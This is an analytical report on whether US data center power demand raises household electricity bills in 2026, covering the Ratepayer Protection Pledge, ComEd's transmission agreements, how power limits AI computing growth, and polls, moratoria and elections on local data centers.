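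On March 4, 2026, seven companies signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. According to the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge Proclamation* (2026), they guarantee that their data centers' energy needs will not raise household electricity costs, and they promise to:

- build, bring or buy the new generation and electricity they need
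- pay for all the new lines and equipment that serve their data centers
- negotiate separate rates with utilities and states, and pay them whether or not they use the power

On paper, the AI companies' commitment covers more than any of the tariffs, because it includes new supply as well as payment for it. But the proclamation contains no penalty, reporting requirement or agency to check compliance, and it describes the rate negotiations as voluntary. *White House and Leading AI Companies Commit to Ratepayer Protection*, by the law firm Perkins Coie, calls the approach industry self-commitment in place of new legal mandates. A household whose bill rose would have no obvious way to enforce the commitment.

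The proclamation also does not specify when the new power must be available. A company could buy enough solar energy to match its data center's annual use and still depend on other plants on a winter evening, when the grid may have the least spare capacity.

In July the administration announced almost 200 more signers of the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, including most Republican governors (Guillén 2026, *Trump expands data center power price pledge*). Democratic governors said the White House had not contacted them, and critics called the pledge a photo opportunity because it is voluntary. The new signers also include utilities and data center developers, according to W.Media's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge to include 200 more utilities and DC developers*. The pledge could still matter if state regulators cite it to the companies in rate cases and write its terms into tariffs.

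### A protection under test in Illinois

In late 2025, Commonwealth Edison (ComEd), the Exelon utility that serves northern Illinois, signed "transmission security agreements" with the developers of eight data centers. Developers of projects of 50 MW or more had to guarantee ten years of transmission revenue and post collateral. ComEd said the eight agreements would keep more than $2 billion in transmission charges off other customers' bills over a decade, according to T&D World's *ComEd announces new transmission security agreements*. The Illinois attorney general's office objected that the guaranteed revenue might not cover the cost of the new lines, Utility Dive reported.

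FERC accepted ComEd's agreement with the developer PowerHouse Hillwood without reviewing whether its terms were fair, a limit that one commissioner stressed in a separate statement. Under a long-standing legal doctrine, FERC presumes that a contract is reasonable if experienced parties negotiated it freely. That presumption suits a dispute between two companies, but other customers didn't take part in the negotiation.

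By July 2026 ComEd had moved to cancel four of the eight agreements, according to New Project Media's *ComEd cancels half of first TSA cluster, PowerHouse plans to protest*. ComEd said the developers of the latest three had withdrawn their requests for service, and that PowerHouse had also failed to provide the required credit support. PowerHouse disputed the cancellation, said it had spent millions of dollars on the project, and accused ComEd of abusing its monopoly.

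On September 22, FERC rejected ComEd's cancellation of the PowerHouse agreement. The planned data center would draw 1.8 GW and cost $20 billion, and its collateral was a $1 letter of credit (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects ComEd's cancellation of PowerHouse Hillwood data center contract*). Under GS-5's formula, a customer of that size would post $2.7 billion in collateral, or $810 million with the full credit reduction.

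The agreements helped expose weak projects early, which is consistent with Exelon's 40% cut to its "high probability" load in the same month. But the dollar of collateral shows that a contract can appear to protect households while giving them almost no protection. No one has yet tested the harder promise that a data center closing in its sixth year will pay for the remaining eight years, because even AEP Ohio's tariff is only 17 months old.

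### Whether the terms are fair to data centers

Developers argue that tariffs like these can overcharge customers who help the system. In a memo on its website, CloudHQ repeats the industry's load-factor argument and adds that customers who avoid peak hours need less new equipment. Minimum payments can also penalize efficiency. If better chips let a data center cut its demand from 500 to 250 MW, it would still pay for 300 MW of generation under GS-5. The utility could respond that it built enough capacity to serve the original 500 MW.

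Virginia's regulator compromised on minimum payments. It refused to base them on a rolling 12-month average, as some large customers had asked, but exempted planned maintenance. Data centers and households also sometimes want the same thing. In the same case, the Data Center Coalition recommended a return of 8.9% for Dominion's shareholders, lower than the 9.25 to 9.5% that the state's consumer counsel proposed. The regulator allowed 9.8%.

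### Which costs the protections reach

| Cost | Main protection | What other customers can still pay |
|---|---|---|
| Lines and substations for one site | Upfront payment, or a high minimum with real collateral | Little |
| Upgrades elsewhere on the grid | FERC's proposed cost recovery agreements | Whatever exceeds the minimum |
| New plants that the utility builds | Minimum generation payment and exit fee | Up to 40% under GS-5, and any cost left after the contract |
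| Existing plants and lines | A separate customer class | Depends on how the regulator divides costs |
| Wholesale energy and capacity prices | New supply or curtailment | Most of the increase |

The evidence for the first row is good because the amounts are known in advance and a utility can collect them before it builds. Protection is weaker further down the table, where costs depend less on a contract with one customer and more on the whole market.

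Some of the largest documented costs also come through market prices. Based on an estimate from PJM's auctions, data centers add roughly $70 a year to the bill of a household that pays the full capacity price. Even if a state adopted every term in GS-5, that $70 would barely change, because the auction price depends on forecast demand across 13 states. PJM's delayed emergency purchase of power would add another cost of this kind unless FERC assigns it to the data centers that make the purchase necessary.

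## What this means for forecasts of computing growth

Tariffs and capacity charges change what a data center pays for electricity, but AI companies also care how soon they can get it. Forecasts of AI progress often start from how much computing these companies will have, because models have so far become more capable as developers trained them with more computation. Chips need electricity, so a shortage could slow AI progress even if chips and money were plentiful.

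### How power enters a computing forecast

A forecaster compares the power that the installed chips would need in a given year with the power that utilities and on-site plants can supply by then. The smaller of the two limits how much computing can be done that year.

Epoch AI estimates the chips' power needs by multiplying the rated power of each type of chip by the number sold, then by 2.5 to cover the rest of the server, networking, cooling and other equipment. By this method, the chips that major manufacturers had sold as of 2025 would need about 30 GW worldwide. The multiplier is much larger than the cooling overhead in the Berkeley model because it applies to the power of the chip alone, not the whole server.

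Suppose companies plan to run 10 million accelerators rated at 1.2 kW each in 2028. They need 10 million × 1.2 kW × 2.5 = 30 GW. If only 24 GW of connections and on-site plants are ready, 8 million chips can run, and the other 2 million can't run until more power is available.

Forecasters treat the largest training runs separately, because a single run has traditionally needed all its power in one place. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a joint project with Epoch AI, uses three trends:

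**growth in power = growth in computation ÷ (growth in chip efficiency × growth in training time)**

The computation used in the largest training runs has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018. EPRI assumes that efficiency will improve 33 to 52% a year and that runs will get 10 to 20% longer each year. At the midpoints, the power they need would grow 4.2 ÷ (1.43 × 1.15), or about 2.6-fold a year. It used to grow 2.2-fold a year because runs were getting 25 to 50% longer annually. Runs now last more than 100 days, and a developer that extends them further risks falling behind competitors.

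In August 2025 EPRI estimated that the largest AI training runs used 100 to 150 MW and projected that they would need 1 to 2 GW by 2028 and more than 4 GW by 2030. In July 2026 Ostrovsky wrote that a run could need 10 GW by the end of the decade if trends continue, more than the roughly 7 GW capacity of the largest US power plant. Developers could split such a run across several sites. An October 2025 study listed in Epoch AI's *AI energy use* outlines a 10 GW run across a dozen sites, but predicts that developers will build multi-gigawatt sites first.

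Measurements of finished sites fit these trends. Epoch AI found in September 2026 that the record for power capacity at one data center had doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown 2.3-fold a year. It also found that the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months, or grown 3.3-fold a year. Dividing the second rate by the first gives about 40% more computing per watt each year, which matches Epoch AI's separate estimate of chip efficiency. Even if a site's power stopped growing, its owner could in principle keep adding computing at about that rate by replacing old chips.

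### Whether power will limit growth before 2030

Epoch AI has become less worried about power. In 2024, its *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* examined four possible limits on fourfold yearly growth in training computation and judged that power would probably be the first limit reached. A December 2025 Epoch AI newsletter argued that power is "less of a bottleneck than you think." Ostrovsky thinks US supply will probably keep up, because an operator that can afford the chips can also afford the power. The consultancy Gartner, however, warns that power may cap data center growth by 2030, according to TechRadar's *Could data center growth halt by 2030?*.

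Epoch AI's projections have risen over the same period. Its 2025 work with EPRI estimated US AI capacity at 5 GW and projected more than 50 GW by 2030. In July 2026 Ostrovsky wrote that the trend would lead to 100 GW. Part of the rise comes from a higher starting point. The 2025 work assumed that the United States has half the world's AI capacity, which implies 10 GW worldwide. Epoch AI's later count for the end of 2025 was three times that, and growth during those few months can explain only some of the difference.

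The 100 GW figure extends a trend and does not estimate what factories and grids can deliver. At 70% use, 100 GW would consume 613 TWh a year. That is nearly as much as the Berkeley team projects for all US data centers in 2030, and more than the 465 TWh the IEA projects for AI-focused data centers worldwide. The IEA projects less because it allows for construction bottlenecks, though it sees more room for growth after 2030.

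### Electricity's share of the cost

A 1 GW AI data center that runs at 85% of capacity uses about 7.45 TWh a year. At $60 per megawatt-hour, that electricity costs about $447 million.

Epoch AI estimates that an AI data center with 1 GW of computing equipment costs about $8.5 billion a year, with the price of the chips and buildings spread over their working lives. Electricity accounts for about $590 million of this under Epoch AI's assumptions of 8.34 cents per kWh, 71% utilization and a cooling overhead of 1.14, leaving $7.9 billion for everything else. The table combines that $7.9 billion with the $60 example and varies Epoch AI's assumption about how long chips last.

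| Case | Electricity per year | Total cost per year | Electricity's share | Added to total by a 50% rise in power price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60 per MWh, 85% use | $447 million | $8.4 billion | 5% | 2.7% |
| Epoch AI's main case | $590 million | $8.5 billion | 7% | 3.5% |
| Chips last 7 years | $590 million | $7 billion | 8% | 4.2% |
| Chips last 3 years | $590 million | $13 billion | 5% | 2.3% |

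The $7.9 billion comes to about $660 million a month, so in the worst case, a finished site with its chips installed but no power loses more in one month of delay than it would pay for a year of electricity. An operator that foresees the delay can send the chips to another site or order them later, and then it loses mainly the use of the building and time against its competitors.

Rules that protect households are unlikely to slow AI companies much, unless the proceedings over them delay connections. PJM's market monitor attributes $6.3 billion of capacity costs for 2028/29 to data centers. PJM expected large loads of about 18 GW that year, so paying the entire amount would cost data centers about $340 million per gigawatt, or 4% of a site's yearly cost. Virginia's GS-5 tariff requires collateral of up to $1.5 billion per gigawatt, compared with the $40 to $50 billion per gigawatt that the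 IEA estimates it costs to build an advanced AI data center, including its computing equipment.

Minimum payments and collateral matter more to a developer that owns only the building and rents it out, because its costs don't include the chips and these charges are a much larger share of what it spends. Operators of ordinary data centers, whose servers are cheaper, also have more reason to care about the price of power.

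Since AI companies can absorb higher prices, other customers may have to cut back first. *AI for AI* (Crosier, Onghai and Sircar, 2026) models the Texas market on that assumption. If data center demand grows by 6 GW a year, other demand grows 3% a year and nobody adds supply, the average wholesale price rises from $30 to $60 per megawatt-hour in ten years. An extra $30 would cost the 1 GW site $223 million a year, the same 2.7% as in the table's first row. The result depends on the price sensitivity assumed for each group, but the cost figures suggest that AI companies could tolerate even higher prices than the model allows.

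### How long it takes to get power

Epoch AI (2025) found that developers can build a gigawatt-scale data center in two years or less. Power equipment takes longer to get. Quartz (2026) reports the research firm Wood Mackenzie's figures for average transformer waits, and the IEA, Xie and colleagues, and Crosier and colleagues give waits for other power equipment.

| What a site needs | Typical wait | Source |
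|---|---|---|
| A gigawatt-scale data center | 2 years or less | Epoch AI |
| Large power transformer | 128 weeks, or 2.5 years | Quartz |
| Transformer that connects a power plant to the grid | 144 weeks, or 2.8 years | Quartz |
| New power plants and transmission lines | 3 to 7 years | Xie and colleagues |
| New gas turbine | 5 to 7 years | IEA; Crosier and colleagues |
| Grid connection, in many places | up to 5 to 10 years | IEA |

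Data centers are only part of the reason for the turbine shortage. US buyers ordered about 54 GW of turbines in 2025, and the IEA traced only about 10% of that directly to data centers. Another 24 GW went to states with large or fast-growing data center demand, but orders also jumped in states with few data centers. Worldwide, the leading manufacturers can make 50 to 60 GW a year, less than customers are ordering.

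High prices may not shorten the wait. Crosier and colleagues point out that each new power plant lowers the market price that its owner's existing plants receive. An owner can therefore have a reason to stop building while demand is still growing.

Some projects are still far below their announced size. OpenAI's Stargate program plans more than 9 GW in the United States by 2029, but by April 2026 only 0.3 GW was running, at Abilene, Texas, with six more sites under construction, according to Epoch AI. Large projects open in stages, so this gap doesn't prove a delay. Local opposition has also blocked or postponed projects, including 20 in the second quarter of 2025.

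Even so, total capacity has kept growing quickly. The IEA's satellite tracking shows that the capacity of the most advanced AI data centers more than tripled in 18 months. Long waits have delayed some sites but have not stopped the industry, partly because companies can choose among many locations and some have found ways to get power without a grid connection.

### On-site gas plants

The fastest way to power a data center so far has been for the company to bring its own generators. Ostrovsky cites xAI, which opened a 140 MW data center in 122 days using gas turbines. The IEA describes a Tennessee site that installed more than 400 MW of turbines in 2024 and 2025, then scaled them back when a 150 MW grid connection opened.

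A site that depends entirely on its own turbines needs many spares. Suppose a 1 GW data center uses 100 MW turbines that each work 95% of the time, and that they fail independently:

- With 10 turbines, all of them have to run at once. The chance is 0.95¹⁰, or 60%, so the site is short of power 40% of the time.
- With 13 turbines, it is short for about 27 hours a year.
- With 16 turbines, it is short for about three minutes a year, which meets the usual industry target of 99.999% reliability.

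This agrees with the IEA's estimate that a site needs 1.3 to 1.7 GW of turbines for each gigawatt of demand. Spare turbines don't help if a single pipeline feeds all the turbines and the gas stops. These sites also need batteries, because the power draw of AI computing changes faster than a turbine can follow. In one case the IEA cites, demand rose from 6 to 30 MW in a quarter of a second.

The IEA estimates that on-site power costs $180 to $220 per megawatt-hour if the turbines work only 85% of the time. At $200, the 1 GW site would pay about $1.5 billion a year for electricity, $1.0 billion more than at $60. That raises its total cost by about 12%, which is a lot for a permanent arrangement but equals the cost of leaving the chips and buildings idle for only seven weeks. On-site gas makes sense as a temporary source of power if it lets a company open even a few months sooner.

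Companies that want to build gas plants at their data centers have trouble getting turbines, because new orders join the same five-year queue as the utilities' orders. Developers have proposed nearly 100 GW of these plants. The IEA tracked 50 GW of them by satellite and found that 75% had not started site work by February 2026, down from almost 90% a year earlier. About 5% were complete, the same share as a year earlier. This slow progress helps explain why the IEA forecasts only 15 to 27 GW by 2030.

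Many large sites will combine power sources. The Abilene campus has a grid connection and permits for about 360 MW of its own gas turbines, according to Xie and colleagues. For Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana, the local utility is adding about 2.3 GW of gas plants and up to 1.5 GW of solar, and Meta's contract covers their cost. Hyperion's planned 5 GW of computing will need still more power.

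### Using less at the peak

Large customers could also avoid the wait by accepting cuts in their power use when demand peaks. Researchers at Duke University estimated that the existing US grid has room for nearly 100 GW of new demand if large customers reduce their yearly use by 0.5%, as Mother Jones (2025) reported. Each cut would last less than three hours on average.

For the 1 GW site, 0.5% is about 44 hours a year at its average draw. Leaving the equipment idle that long costs about $40 million, less than a tenth of the electricity bill. On cost alone, almost any AI company should accept that cost to open a year earlier.

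The national total overstates the power a particular site can count on. Mughees and colleagues note that a region with plenty of power can have little spare capacity at the substation where a data center wants to connect. They also distinguish training, which data center operators schedule themselves, from answering users' queries, which usually can't wait. Batteries and backup generators can cover a shortfall, but only if data center operators coordinate with grid operators. In July 2026, a fault on a Northern Virginia transmission line led data centers to drop more than 3 GW of demand without warning, and voltage rose across the region until grid operators restored normal conditions.

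### Building in other countries

Almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Carnegie calls that lead fragile because grid capacity and permits are becoming harder to get in the United States and political opposition is growing, while Gulf states offer energy and capital.

Few other countries have grids large enough to take over much of the growth. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that the 30 GW US AI data centers may need by late 2027 would be about a quarter of Japan's generating capacity, half of France's and 90% of Britain's. The Middle East has almost 10 GW of proposed data centers, but the conflict there makes them riskier. Epoch AI judged in April 2026 that a long closure of the Strait of Hormuz probably wouldn't derail computing growth, though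 it could slow construction and disrupt Gulf investment.

A move abroad would lower the electricity forecast for the United States while leaving the forecast for the world's computing almost unchanged.

### Why unbuilt requests do not mean slow computing growth

Most of the data centers that developers have requested will never open, but AI computing can still grow as fast as chip supply allows. The IEA cites analysts who estimate that makers of high-bandwidth memory, which every advanced AI chip needs, can supply enough for at most about 25 GW of AI servers a year through 2027. Cooling and other overhead would raise the added grid demand to roughly 30 GW a year worldwide.

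Developers had requested 498 GW in Texas alone by August 2026, as much as 17 years of that output. If they built only 6% of it, Texas would have room for every AI server the world can make in a year. A completion rate that would be a disaster for a utility's forecast could therefore be enough for the AI industry. (Some of the requests are for cryptocurrency mines and other uses, so the true ratio is somewhat lower.)

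Chip supply also provides a way to check power forecasts without relying on requests. ERCOT's April filing included 256 GW of large customers by 2032. Total memory output from 2027 to 2032, at the present limit, would support only about 180 GW of AI data centers worldwide. Even the 65 GW that ERCOT provisionally counted as firm would take more than a third of that.

The ceiling will rise as memory companies open new factories. If their output grows 30% a year after 2027, the six-year total is about 380 GW, and 65 GW is 17% of it. That share is still large for one state, but no longer implausible. The check also depends partly on power, because companies consider how much electricity they expect to have when they order chips.

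### What would show that power is the limit

The current evidence suggests that memory is scarcer than power. Memory prices rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, and inventories fell from almost four months' supply to about three weeks, according to the IEA. Buyers wouldn't bid up memory for chips they couldn't power. If power became the tighter limit, chip and memory prices would fall, unsold stock would build up, and companies would pay more for sites that already had a grid connection.

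A power shortage would also show up in construction records. Epoch AI uses satellite images and permits to estimate when a data center opens, usually assuming that it starts running 150 days after the roof is finished, or later if cooling or power equipment is missing. More finished buildings missing the 150-day mark would be direct evidence of a shortage. So would a widening gap between the chips manufacturers have sold and the chips at working sites, although Epoch AI's site database covers only about 44% of the world's AI computing, according to its *AI data centers*.

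Money could run short before chips or power. The IEA's outlook implies $3.9 trillion of data center investment between 2026 and 2030, more than technology companies can pay from their own income. But Epoch AI concluded in an August 2026 study of Anthropic's expansion that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. If investors pulled back, orders for chips and requests for power would fall together, and utilities would be left with power plants built for demand that never arrived.

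Power is most likely to become the limit on computing growth between about 2028 and 2030. A new memory factory takes around two years to build, so the chip shortage could ease in 2028, but a gas turbine ordered today may not arrive until 2031 or later. Growth in those years will depend heavily on the turbines and grid connections that companies have already secured, and on how many data centers agree to use less power when demand peaks.

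## How electricity bills affect public acceptance of data centers

Local approval for data centers became much harder to get in 2026. Opposition has grown in polls, local governments have passed hundreds of restrictions, and candidates in both parties have campaigned against new projects. Electricity bills are one reason for the opposition, but the evidence suggests they aren't the main one.

### What the 2026 polls asked

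In March, 71% of American adults opposed building AI data centers in their area, including 48% who were strongly opposed, and 27% were in favor. These figures come from Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, a survey of 1,000 adults. Gallup asked the same form of question about nuclear plants in that survey, and 53% opposed having one nearby. Opposition to nuclear plants has never exceeded 63% since Gallup first asked in 2001.

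Other pollsters asked different questions and got different results. The lowest figure in the table comes from a survey by Public First and ITIF, a think tank that wants more data centers built (Route Fifty, *Data centers are Americans’ least favored development, poll finds*, 2026). The other polls come from the University of Virginia (National Security Institute, *Data Center Opinion Project*, 2026), the University of Pennsylvania (Annenberg Public Policy Center, *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds*, 2026), Heatmap News (*The No. 1 Reason Americans Would Support a Data Center*, 2026), Politico (*Data center backlash builds as midterms near*, 2026) and Rasmussen Reports (*57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction*).

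| Poll | Date in 2026 | Sample | What it asked about | Oppose | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | March 2–18 | 1,000 adults | AI data centers in your area | 71% | 27% |
| National Security Institute | June | 3,200 adults | A new data center in your area "to support artificial intelligence" | 65% | under 20% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June 16–July 19 | 1,320 adult citizens | New data centers in your area | 61% | 14% |
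| Public First and ITIF | August | Adults | A new data center in your community, as one of ten kinds of project | 46% | 26% |
| Heatmap News | early October | 2,500 adults | A hypothetical data center in your area | over 70% | – |
| Politico | October | Adults | A data center within three miles of home | 50% | – |
| Rasmussen Reports | published November 23 | Voters | Construction of a local data center | 57% | – |

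Much of the difference between the polls comes from how many respondents took a side. Almost all of Gallup's did, while a quarter of Annenberg's chose neither side. Among people who took a side, opponents made up 72% in Gallup's poll, 81% in Annenberg's and 64% in Public First's.

Trends are easier to judge within one pollster's series. Opposition rose from 49% to 61% in Annenberg's surveys between spring and summer, and from 28% to 50% in Politico's between January and October. Heatmap News found a slight increase in support in October, the first in its polling for more than a year.

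### Opposition to the site and opposition to AI

Growing hostility to AI doesn't explain the rise in opposition to local data centers. That opposition rose 12 points in Annenberg's surveys, while the share of people who expect AI to harm the country over the next decade stayed about the same, at 42% in the spring and 39% in the summer. Heavy AI users are much less pessimistic about AI than people who never use it, but they are almost as likely to oppose a local data center (60% compared with 64%).

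Views of AI seem to affect the overall level of opposition. *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026), by researchers at the National Security Institute, describes a randomized experiment comparing data centers with warehouses, nuclear plants and landfills. It concludes that people judge the other three on their own merits but judge data centers by their opinion of the AI industry. Heatmap News likewise found much more support for data centers that run streaming, online banking or GPS.

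Two YouGov surveys in late 2025 suggest that the wording of a question strongly affects support for data centers. In November, Stephen Ansolabehere of Harvard asked 1,000 Americans how they felt about several kinds of large facility. On a scale from 0 (strong opposition) to 1 (strong support), data centers scored 0.51, below car factories and warehouses but above petrochemical plants (Salata Institute, *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices*, 2026). In December, researchers at Caltech first told 2,247 registered voters how much water and electricity a Microsoft site used to train AI, and more than 60% then opposed a local data center (Clark and Halsey, *AI Data Centers Are Not Popular, But Does It Matter?*, 2026). The samples also differed, but opinion probably didn't shift that far in a month.

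Only 8% of Americans know that they live near a data center, and another 15% think they might, according to Fortune (2026). Most people who answer surveys about data centers are therefore relying on what they have heard.

### How much bills matter among the reasons

In April, Gallup asked 2,054 members of its panel to explain their views on data centers in their own words. Half of the opponents mentioned excessive use of resources, including 18% who mentioned water and 18% who mentioned energy. Another 16% mentioned pollution. About one in five mentioned quality of life, including traffic and the loss of land for other uses, and a similar share mentioned economic costs, including higher utility bills, the cost of living and public subsidies. Among supporters, 55% mentioned jobs.

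People mention bills much more often when the pollster suggests them. In May the polling firm Verasight gave 1,000 adults a list of things they might consider if a company proposed a data center nearby. According to *What Americans weigh when a data center comes to town* (2026), 58.8% chose higher energy or water prices and 50.4% chose negative environmental effects.

Ansolabehere used statistics to try to separate the reasons people support or oppose data centers. People who thought a data center would lower electricity prices were 36 percentage points more likely to support one than people who thought it would raise them. The gap fell by about half once he accounted for their views on pollution, jobs, growth and quality of life. Quality of life mattered nearly three times as much as any other factor, but the category is vague, and people who expect to struggle with bills may well count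 that as a worse quality of life.

In Gallup's March survey, opposition to data centers was 73% among people who worry about the availability and cost of energy and 65% among those who don't, a gap of 8 points. The gap between people who worry about the environment and those who don't was 26 points.

### Perceived and measured effects on rates

*The Infrastructure Divide* (2026) reports a Pew survey from early 2026 in which 38% of Americans said data centers raise home energy costs and 6% said they have a positive effect. The Rainey Center, an advocacy group, found in March that 34% of voters believed data centers were raising their own electricity costs, including 15% who said the increase was significant. In Ansolabehere's survey, a much larger share, 66%, expected an increase if a data center opened nearby.

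For the years up to 2024, the public belief that data centers raise electricity bills is mostly stronger than the evidence supports. Studies of that period estimate effects on household rates ranging from a small decrease to an increase of about 2%, and other causes, such as wildfires and old equipment, raised rates more. But people are also judging what will happen next. Virginia's auditors project large increases in that state, and demand forecasts have already raised capacity prices in PJM. Fortune (2026) cites a Goldman Sachs projection that the AI buildout will raise electricity costs by 6% between 2026 and 2027 and another 3% by 2028.

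Some of the figures that reach voters are probably too high. In *'People really effing hate data centers'* (2026), Gioino cites an estimate that data centers' effect on one PJM auction added about $16 a month to the average Ohio bill. PJM's market monitor put that effect at $9.3 billion. Spread over all the electricity PJM's customers use, that is about $11 a month for a household that uses 29 kWh a day, and some of the $11 is the data centers' own share.

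Voters blame several other causes more than data centers for rising utility costs. The Center for American Progress (2026), a left-leaning think tank, asked voters what was most responsible. Utilities' profits ranked first, followed by the oil and gas industry, the aging grid and, in fourth place, AI data centers. Trump voters ranked data centers third and Harris voters ranked them sixth, although Democrats oppose local data centers more strongly than Republicans do. If anger about bills were driving the opposition, one would expect Republicans to be the stronger opponents.

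### Whether evidence or money changes minds

The Caltech survey randomly assigned respondents to three groups. The first read only how much water and electricity the Microsoft site would use. The second also read that the water would fill 17 Olympic pools or supply seven golf courses for a month, and the third also read that the electricity would power 100,000 homes or one aluminum smelter. Opposition was about the same in all three groups, though with roughly 750 people in each, the test could have missed a change of less than about five points. None of the groups received information about electricity bills.

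The Rainey Center tested messages about bills and reports that voters who heard about the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, the companies' promise to cover their own power costs, became more supportive by a net 22 points. The net figure is the share of people who say a message makes them more supportive minus the share who say it makes them less supportive. In Rainey's March test of a message about recycled water, a net of 20 meant that 33% felt more supportive, 13% felt less supportive, and 54% reported no change or had no answer. Respondents who say "more supportive" may still oppose data centers, and there was no comparison group.

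If the 66% of people who expect prices to rise all believed a guarantee that prices won't change, total support would rise by about 6 points, by a rough estimate from Ansolabehere's numbers. After his adjustment, support is about 18 points higher among people who expect prices to fall than among those who expect them to rise. A guarantee promises only no change, so the estimate uses half that difference, or 9 points. The true effect could be smaller because the correlation may not be causal, or larger if the guarantee also made people trust the company more.

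Direct payments might do more to increase acceptance. The National Security Institute asked people who did not support a local data center what one-time tax rebate would change their minds. The median answer was $10,000, and 22% would require more than $1 million. Paying $10,000 to every resident of a median-sized county would cost $240 million. Including chips, that is about 0.5% of the cost of a 1 GW AI data center and about 5% of the cost of a 100 MW one.

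The $10,000 also suggests that people want compensation for more than their bills. An extra $11 a month, the estimate above for one PJM auction, is worth about $2,600 today if it lasts forever and the discount rate is 5%. Only the highest projection for Virginia, $37 a month, comes close to the median answer, at about $8,900. (The answers are hypothetical, and people tend to name high prices when nobody is offering them money.)

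Real decisions offer little evidence on whether rate protection wins support. Politico reports that President Trump wrote in October that unpopular data centers "have become extremely popular when a financial deal is struck," and urged developers to pay communities a "dividend." But opposition kept rising after seven companies signed the pledge in March. AEP Ohio's tariff, one of the stricter ones, had been in force for 16 months when voters in at least 14 Ohio municipalities passed bans or other restrictions. This shows that formal protection wasn't enough to prevent a backlash, but not that it fails to win support, because the tariff covers only one utility's territory and capacity prices rose in the meantime.

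### Moratoria and cancelled projects

*Data Center Constructions in the United States* (Miklian, 2026) reports that local governments have adopted 603 moratoria (temporary bans) and other restrictions on data centers since 2017, 534 of them in 2026. These restrictions are in 445 counties, about 14% of U.S. counties. Miklian counts a county as restricted if any city, town or township in it has acted, so most of the county's land may still be open to data centers. The compilers of the underlying list flagged 234 of the 603 entries for further checking.

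More than half of these counties, 256, had no recorded project when they acted. In counties that had one, governments most often acted within six months of its announcement. In July, New York's governor ordered the first statewide moratorium, a one-year pause on new hyperscale data centers (Gearino (2026), in *Data Center Forecasts Keep Climbing and So Does Public Opposition*). The Texas pause on grid connections instead resulted from the audit of speculative requests.

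Counts of stopped projects vary with the definition:

| Source of count | What it includes | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap News, cited by Clark and Halsey | Cancelled projects | 6 in 2024; 25 in 2025 |
| Data Center Watch, cited by Fortune | Projects that opposition blocked or delayed | at least 75 in the first quarter of 2026, worth $130 billion |
| Miklian | Projects cancelled for any reason, out of 898 with a known county and announcement month | 95 by October 2026 |

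The Data Center Watch figure counts a project delayed by three months the same as one that never opens. Developers who have run out of money or can't get a grid connection may instead blame local opposition.

The effect of local restrictions on data center construction is hard to isolate in Miklian's data. Of 110 projects in counties that adopted a restriction within six months of the project's announcement, 16% had started construction by October 2026, compared with 47% of the other 788. But most of the 110 were announced in 2026 and had less time to start. After Miklian accounted for the month of announcement and the size of the project, the gap shrank from 31 points to 8, with a 95% confidence interval from 17 points lower to 2 points higher for projects in counties with restrictions. Developers had cancelled 24 of the 110, but 10 of those cancellations came before the restriction.

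Many restrictions also exempt the project that prompted them. Independence, Missouri, paused new applications but let a data center already under review continue. Birmingham, Alabama, did the same for two projects in permitting. These exemptions may explain why 17 of 71 projects had started where residents organized before the restriction, compared with only one of 39 where the restriction came before any recorded protest. By the time residents organize against a site, its developer may already have the right to build.

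### Elections in which bills were an issue

In November 2025, Democrats unseated two Republicans on Georgia's utility commission. Clark and Halsey credit the Democrats' campaign on data center demand, but Georgia Power's customers were also paying for two new nuclear reactors. Democrats won the governors' races in New Jersey and Virginia the same day. Mikie Sherrill had promised to freeze electricity rates in New Jersey, where bills had just jumped, and Abigail Spanberger had said in Virginia that data centers should pay their fair share.

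Data centers were a much larger issue in the November 2026 midterms. Gioino reports that Abdul El-Sayed won Michigan's Senate race with a plan that called for "no rate hikes," and that Sherrod Brown defeated Senator Jon Husted in Ohio after calling him "the face of data centers." Politico counted 579 ads mentioning data centers in competitive races. Nearly all were negative, and Democrats ran almost 80% of them.

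The issue's effect on the vote is hard to measure. The president's party usually loses ground in midterms, and voters were angry about the overall cost of living. Both candidates for governor of Ohio proposed moratoria, so the issue can't easily explain why Amy Acton beat Vivek Ramaswamy. In Michigan, El-Sayed's opponent also supported a one-year pause. In Politico's October poll, 46% of Americans didn't know where their own House candidate stood on data centers.

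Ballot questions are better evidence because voters decided on data centers alone. Miklian found 42 such questions in eight states on November 3, and the side against data centers won every one, with a median of 77% of the vote. Of the 38 places he could match to 2024 results, 29 had voted for Trump. A question is more likely to reach the ballot where people have already organized, so these places aren't typical. It's also unclear from the results whether people voted because of bills, water, noise or something else.

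### What companies offer and what critics answer

Besides the pledge on power costs, companies have made promises about local effects. According to Gizmodo, Google says that by 2030 it will replenish more water than its sites consume, and that it will modernize water systems in neighboring communities and report its water use every year. ITIF argues that data centers are to AI what highways were to cars, and that the country would lose investment and technological leadership by blocking them.

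Supporters of data centers most often cite jobs and tax revenue as benefits, and critics dispute both. According to George Mason University (2026), which draws on the state audit, a typical finished data center in Virginia employs about 50 people, and about four-fifths of the 74,000 jobs the industry supports there each year are temporary construction jobs. Tax breaks reduce the revenue. The Spokesman-Review reports a poll in which Virginians' support for tax breaks for large data centers fell from 61% in 2023 to 37% in 2026, and 67% wanted to end the state's sales-tax exemption.

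Critics also object to secrecy. In a July poll of 2,202 registered voters for Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, 77% were concerned that officials negotiate data center agreements without public input. Miklian found 15 counties where local reporters had announced an upcoming meeting or vote, and the median notice was 12 days. The Rainey Center, which favors building data centers, found that 66% of voters would require companies to sign a community benefits agreement before construction starts. Such an agreement would also address the main complaint about the pledge, which is that nobody can enforce it.

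### How far acceptance could slow building

In February, Clark and Halsey judged that grid connections were a bigger obstacle than local opposition, because the largest operators prefer to expand sites they already have. Most of the 603 restrictions came later. But developers need only a small share of the sites they have proposed, and 73% of the counties with a recorded project have no restriction. Data Center Watch valued the projects blocked or delayed in early 2026 at $130 billion. That amounts to only about 3 GW if the figure includes chips, but could be several times more if it covers mainly buildings.

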